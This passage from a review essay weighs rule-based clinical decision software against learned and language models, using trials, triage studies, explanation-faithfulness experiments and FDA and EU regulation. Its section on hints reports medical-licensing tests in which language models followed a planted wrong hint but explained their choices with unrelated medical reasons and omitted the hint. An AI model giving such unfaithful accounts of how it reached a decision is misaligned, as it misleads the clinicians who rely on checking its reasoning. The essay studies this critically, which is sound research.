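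No comparable trial of the San Diego system exists. The closest evidence on language models comes from primary care, where decisions that reviewers rated more highly did not clearly lead to better outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics, with a prompt designed to keep it in line with national guidelines. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors, to work with or without the tool. Reviewers were more likely to rate treatment plans as appropriate in the group with the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the result was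 also compatible with no effect. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but not a much smaller reduction.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool in the same network, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The results of both studies could be true, because many primary care patients recover regardless of their treatment plan, and correcting a plan often makes no difference that a 14-day follow-up could detect.

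Reviewers who only read the notes can also be misled, because they can judge whether a plan fits the notes but can't check the notes against the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers in two Nigerian clinics wrote a plan for each patient, got feedback from a language model and revised the plan. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians who had examined the same patients, and didn't know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results were mixed. The feedback led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative.

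This affects how to interpret guideline agreement scores. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that primary care physicians' plans for written cases matched the reference guidance 70.0% of the time with AI help, up from 50.5%. They acknowledge that doctors often have sound reasons to depart from a standard pathway, such as other illnesses, the patient's wishes or what is available locally.

### A triage rule against learned models

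In one study of emergency departments, learned models predicted outcomes better than a rule. Nurses or doctors in many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) to sort patients into five levels by how urgent they seem and how many tests and treatments they will probably need. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) compared the ESI with four models trained on facts available at triage, testing how well each predicted which patients would go straight to intensive care or die in hospital. The ESI level alone had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.86 for a neural network.

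In the 40,641 test visits, 823 patients had one of these outcomes:

| | Patients flagged | Critical patients found | Critical patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI levels 1 and 2 | 5,814 | 409 | 414 |
| Neural network | 10,298 | 657 | 166 |

The network found 248 more of the critical patients and raised about 18 extra flags for each of them. That is worthwhile if a flag means a second look from a nurse, but perhaps not if it means an intensive-care bed.

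The comparison somewhat favours the network, which had the patient's vital signs, main complaint and other illnesses, while the ESI provided only a number from 1 to 5. The ESI also relies heavily on judgement, so it is not a rule in the sense that our ventilation code is. In a more recent triage study, boosted trees barely beat triage level combined with vital signs, so the network's advantage in 2019 may have come largely from using more information, which a better rule could also use.

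Newer work on language models often measures agreement with clinicians instead of patient outcomes. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) told seven models to apply the ESI to 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, then compared the models' levels with those the physicians had assigned. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.176 for the fast version of GPT-5 to 0.467 for DeepSeek. The models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the physicians had. This study counts that as an error, but in Raita's study about half of the critical patients had been in the three less urgent levels. A model that rated such patients as more urgent would agree less with the physicians but might save lives. It might also just crowd the department, and only the patients' outcomes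 could show which.

### Two guidelines and one patient

Following several good guidelines at once can produce bad care. *Epidemiological strategies for adapting clinical practice guidelines* describes how Cynthia Boyd and colleagues in 2005 combined the recommendations for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with several chronic diseases. Each recommendation made sense for one of her diseases, but together they gave her 12 medicines in 19 doses and a complicated set of other instructions. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, which examined 12 British guidelines, explains that committees largely write as though each patient had a single condition.

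Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, searched for such conflicts automatically. They took 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes that also protects the kidneys. Language models turned each recommendation into a set of conditions $C$ and an action $A$. A logic solver then looked for pairs of rules that could apply to the same patient and require opposite actions:

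$$C_1 \land C_2 \text{ is possible, and } A_1 \text{ contradicts } A_2$$

Outright contradictions, where two rules have the same conditions and opposite advice, were rare, with only 37 pairs. Xie and Du report that 90.6% of the conflicts, or 2,442 pairs, arise only where the conditions overlap. For example, one rule recommends the drug for chronic kidney disease and another warns against it in people with low blood pressure. Neither is wrong, and a patient with only one of the problems would never reveal the conflict. (These are pairs of rules, so the figures don't show how many real patients are affected.)

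Language models were poor at spotting such conflicts on their own. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.298, compared with 0.861 for the system with the solver. The test favours the solver, because Xie and Du built the test from their own system's output, which clinical experts then corrected. The translation step was also unreliable and got about a fifth of the rules wrong. The most common mistake was losing context, as when a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" became a rule for everybody.

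Once a conflict is found, someone still has to decide whether protecting a patient's kidneys over the next ten years is worth the risk of a fall this week. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on planning treatment for patients with several diseases. The best ones addressed every clinical goal but gave incomplete advice, and some added unnecessary drugs that created new conflicts.

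Committees can't write a guideline for every combination of diseases, because 20 common conditions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and few of those have been studied in trials. *Italian guidelines on management of persons with multimorbidity and polypharmacy* makes 14 recommendations for people with several diseases or many medicines, but reports too little evidence to answer all of its questions. Hospital records do include these patients, which is a real argument for learning from those records, despite the confounding.

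### Departing from a known rule

People who favour rules can accept nearly all of this, because they don't need a guideline to be right for every patient as long as it is clear enough for a doctor to see where it is wrong for this one and say so. In the San Diego review, the physicians could point to vomiting blood as a missing exception, and the developers could add it to the bedside list. RepFlow-CFR's preferences are harder to challenge because they give a doctor no condition to dispute. In San Diego they depended heavily on severity scores and on how long patients had been in hospital, while in Irvine a recent change in the size variation of red blood cells was among the strongest influences.

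The reply is a good one, but a visible departure isn't necessarily justified. In the Kenyan trial, a panel of family physicians examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice completely in about a fifth of cases and rejected it in slightly more. The panel thought the officer's response was clinically justified only 28% of the time. It could judge this because both the advice and the response were recorded, but it did so after the patients had gone home.

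Hospitals could also discourage doctors from departing from a rule. O'Rourke reports that the American Thoracic Society has marked its advice on noninvasive ventilation (NIV) for patients with high carbon dioxide as a candidate for a future performance measure. If such a measure counted every patient who met the criteria and didn't get NIV as a failure, a doctor who withheld it from someone vomiting blood would lower the hospital's score.

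## Whether clinicians can check the decision

If software recommends a mask for a patient who is vomiting blood, the doctor can overrule it only if she notices the problem in time. Supporters of rules think a cited rule makes this easier, because she can check the rule's conditions against the patient. This works only if the explanation reflects how the software reached its decision, the doctor has the time and knowledge to check it, and her check improves the final decision.

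### Hints that models followed but did not mention

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the decision depended on, and a medically sound explanation can still be unfaithful. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The models got 86% to 92% right. When the team added a hint naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint when they explained their answers, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases.

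Following the hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the answer may well know it. But the explanations gave medical reasons for a choice that the hint had probably decided, so a doctor who checked those reasons would miss the actual basis for the choice. Hospital notes contain many such hints. If they include a colleague's plan for high-flow oxygen, for example, a model might follow the plan and then justify it with the blood gases.

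Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to explain its answer in steps, blacked out the part of the question behind one step, and asked again. This changed the answer for about 10% of the steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test with six mostly small models and 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

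Some of the other 77% to 90% of stated reasons may also have influenced the model's answers. Suppose our patient's record gives a pH of 7.31 and also mentions "respiratory acidosis". If either fact is enough for the model to conclude that the blood is acidic, removing only one changes nothing, and the test counts both as unused. The test can also count a reason as used when it wasn't. OpenBioLLM, the weakest of the six models, changed its answer 28% of the time when a concept was removed, but it also departed from its usual answer in about 27% of repeated runs with nothing removed. Much of the 28% could therefore be random variation, unless the removal runs used a less random setting.

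The same doubt applies to the most striking result from Bolla and colleagues. Removing a concept changed correct answers less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%). They attribute this to shortcuts that the models justify afterwards. But easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer, and models' answers are less stable on hard questions, so we would expect this pattern even if the explanations were faithful.

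The hint experiment is better evidence, because the researchers planted the cause of the answer themselves. But it doesn't test rules, since neither team put a guideline in the prompt. A hospital could test its own system by changing one fact that the explanation cites and seeing whether the recommendation changes, much as Steging and colleagues tested their networks.

Comparing a model's explanation with an expert's reasoning doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating Transparent Reasoning in Large Language Models for Accountable Critical Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for 511 hospital notes, using reasoning that physicians had marked up step by step. A good match shows that the written reasoning is sound, but the model may have reached its answer some other way, just as it can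 reach the right answer by the wrong pathway. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the general point that a checklist can be used to verify what a model states but not why it stated it, so testing faithfulness requires an intervention.

### The trace of a rule executor

Ordinary code avoids this problem. The checks it lists are the ones that produced the decision, and anyone can run them again. Here is what the ventilation rule might print for our patient:

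```
copd_exacerbation = yes     condition met
pH = 7.38  (<= 7.35?)       condition NOT met
result: do not recommend noninvasive ventilation
```

The trace accurately shows how the decision was reached, but the decision is wrong because the language model that filled in the fields copied yesterday's pH instead of today's, which is 7.31. A doctor who has just seen the blood gas result would spot the error in seconds. One who hasn't would be more likely to catch it if the trace also showed when the sample was taken and linked to the result.

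Longer rules are harder to check. MedDEx's lung cancer form includes the tumour's size, what it has invaded and which lymph nodes contain cancer. MedDEx's models often got the stage wrong, and a doctor who checks all these entries has more or less staged the tumour herself. MedDEx also has a language model write the final treatment plan, so any reasons in the plan are generated text and lack the guarantee that the trace provides.

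### Quoting the guideline

A language model can't print a trace of this kind, but it can quote the guideline it relied on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well 14 models do this. They wrote 222 questions answerable from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, gave every model the same relevant sections, and told it to attach an exact quotation to each clinical claim. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and another language model then judged whether the quotation supported every part of the claim.

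| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the models quoted too little, though they rarely invented quotations. For our patient, an answer might say to start ventilation when the pH is at most 7.35 and the PaCO2 is above 45, but quote only the words about pH. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections again for better quotations, they found full support for most of the remaining claims by the stronger models, but a doctor couldn't have confirmed those claims from the quotations originally shown. Even a complete quotation confirms only that the guideline contains the rule, so the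 doctor still has to decide whether the rule fits the patient.

### Radiologists with three kinds of advice

Experiments on doctors can test whether explanations help them catch errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists and gave each of them 20 cases that each included a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

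| Advice | GPT-4 correct | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over working alone | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The results are ranges because the team reported cases with correct explanations separately from cases with incorrect ones. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The step-by-step group also did 7.2 points better than the group given only the diagnosis, though the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 14 points.

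Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors. It may help compared with seeing the list of five options, which they suggest looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. But the comparison with the bare diagnosis doesn't support their conclusion, because radiologists who saw no reasoning followed wrong advice about as rarely. The clearer differences are that GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned in steps, and radiologists were more willing to follow it when it was right.

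The team tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of GPT-4 being correct. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant. But that restriction also excludes cases where the format could have mattered most. The 30% figure is uncertain too, because GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four of the 20 cases. The team also reports that GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists, so the doctors' checking didn't improve on accepting its answers.

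### Advice that comes with citations

None of the radiologists' explanations cited a guideline. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing guideline citations. Its system searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports on skin disease and linked its answers to what it found. Forty-six physicians answered each question alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

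Most of the interest is in the cases where either the physician or the system was right, but not both:

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| System right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| System wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A supportive citation made physicians more likely to change their minds, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. This is reasonable, because a citation that seems to support the answer is evidence that the answer is right. When the citation seemed supportive (left-hand column), the system was right in 121 disagreements and the physician in 23, odds of about five to one, compared with two to one when it didn't (right-hand column). But the check fails when the answer is wrong and its source looks convincing, which is when a patient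 most needs it.

The physicians judged the citations themselves, so the table doesn't prove that citations caused the difference. A doctor who is already persuaded by an answer may find its sources more supportive. Chanda and colleagues also didn't include a group that saw the answers without any sources. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to identical advice with or without the guideline passage, and include enough wrong advice to see how they respond to it.

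### Deferring too much and overriding too much

Experience helps doctors resist bad advice, but not enough to make their checking reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate (12 of the last 40), so the drop may be a different size in practice.

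*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. This favours a rule with three conditions, which a clinician can check faster than a page of reasoning. The review also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce this deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Doctors can also check a decision and reach the wrong conclusion. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians and a trained image model initially disagreed on 499 assessments. The clinicians were right in 379 of the 395 assessments where they accepted the model's diagnosis, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected it. A doctor's veto improves care only if she is right more often than the system in the cases where she uses it, which is hard to achieve when the system predicts well.

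Patients are in a worse position to judge. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* describes a study in which 300 people without medical expertise rated answers to medical questions from doctors and an AI. Physicians had sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy. The participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and said they were likely to follow them, even where the advice could have harmed them. The study doesn't show that clinicians would do the same, but it is a reason not to treat a patient's satisfaction with an explanation as a check on its accuracy.

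### What the FDA asks for

American law nevertheless makes the doctor's check a condition for exempting some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which software qualifies. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's judgement instead of directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. A product that fails any of these conditions isn't banned, but the FDA oversees it as a device.

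A rule executor fits the review condition best. One of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines, meets the condition because it names the guidelines, shows how the patient's facts match their criteria and reports any missing information. MedDEx in its tested form might have trouble reporting missing information, given how its code handles tumours that haven't been tested for mutations.

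Task-trained predictors can qualify too. The guidance allows recommendations based on machine learning if the doctor can find out which inputs the model used, which patients' data the developers used and how well the model performed. In another example, a product that recommends follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases doesn't qualify because the doctor can't see the inputs, the make-up of the data or the variables that most influenced the result. Better disclosure might fix all three problems. It would be harder to qualify a discharge model that relies on the hospital's audit log, because the FDA wants inputs whose meaning a clinician can understand.

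The guidance suggests identifying a guideline by its date or version. A developer can do this for a rule in a language model's prompt, but hardly for one in its weights. The guidance also recommends showing how the logic applied to the particular patient. A language model will readily produce such an account, but the guidance doesn't call for evidence that the account reflects how the model reached its decision.

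None of these distinctions would help our patient's doctor much. The FDA thinks clinicians don't have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, so software for time-critical decisions fails the condition however readable it is. Starting ventilation in someone with a falling pH is probably such a decision, so even the three-line rule would probably count as a medical device. The law firm Covington complains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

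Under the condition about supporting judgement, the FDA generally prefers a list of options to a single directive, though it makes exceptions where only one option is appropriate. In the radiology experiment, however, doctors followed wrong advice most often when it was presented as a list.

Generative AI may get its own rules. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market yet uses it in a regulated way. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices and asked for comments. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors have since told the agency that developers should be responsible for the tools' safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. This position is hard to reconcile with a rule that relies on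 the doctor's own review.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union puts more duties on the developer. Under its AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. The instructions must let users interpret the output. The design must also let the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

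A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, which include triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, the duties will apply from August 2, 2028.

The Act doesn't require a model that people can read, so a black box with good documentation and a working override could comply. The Act may not cover a system that only carries out rules written by people, because its preamble excludes such systems from the definition of AI. Adding a language model to fill in the fields would probably bring the whole system back within that definition.

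### Readable models or tested ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further than either regulator. She argued in 2019 that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model performs as well. She reasoned that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to the black box, because a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the model and make the black box unnecessary. If the explanation matches the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for one in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

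Rudin also argued that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. In her best-known example, a few if-then rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. Caruana's readable pneumonia model slightly outperformed random forests, which supports her claim. The evidence is weaker for free text, where no readable model does what a language model does. Her principle doesn't apply there, because it requires a readable alternative that performs equally well.

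London and others who think tested reliability is enough can cite the experiments on doctors. If radiologists reject wrong advice about as often without the reasoning as with it, an explanation is a weak safeguard, and knowing the error rate would be more useful to a hospital. The FDA's discussion paper leans toward this view. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), it proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

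But the experiments and Rudin's argument partly concern different readers. The experiments concern a doctor who sees one recommendation and has to accept or reject it. Rudin's argument is stronger for developers and specialists who examine the whole model before anyone uses it. Testing on past cases would have missed the pneumonia network's mistake about asthma, but people found it by reading rules while no patient was waiting for an answer.
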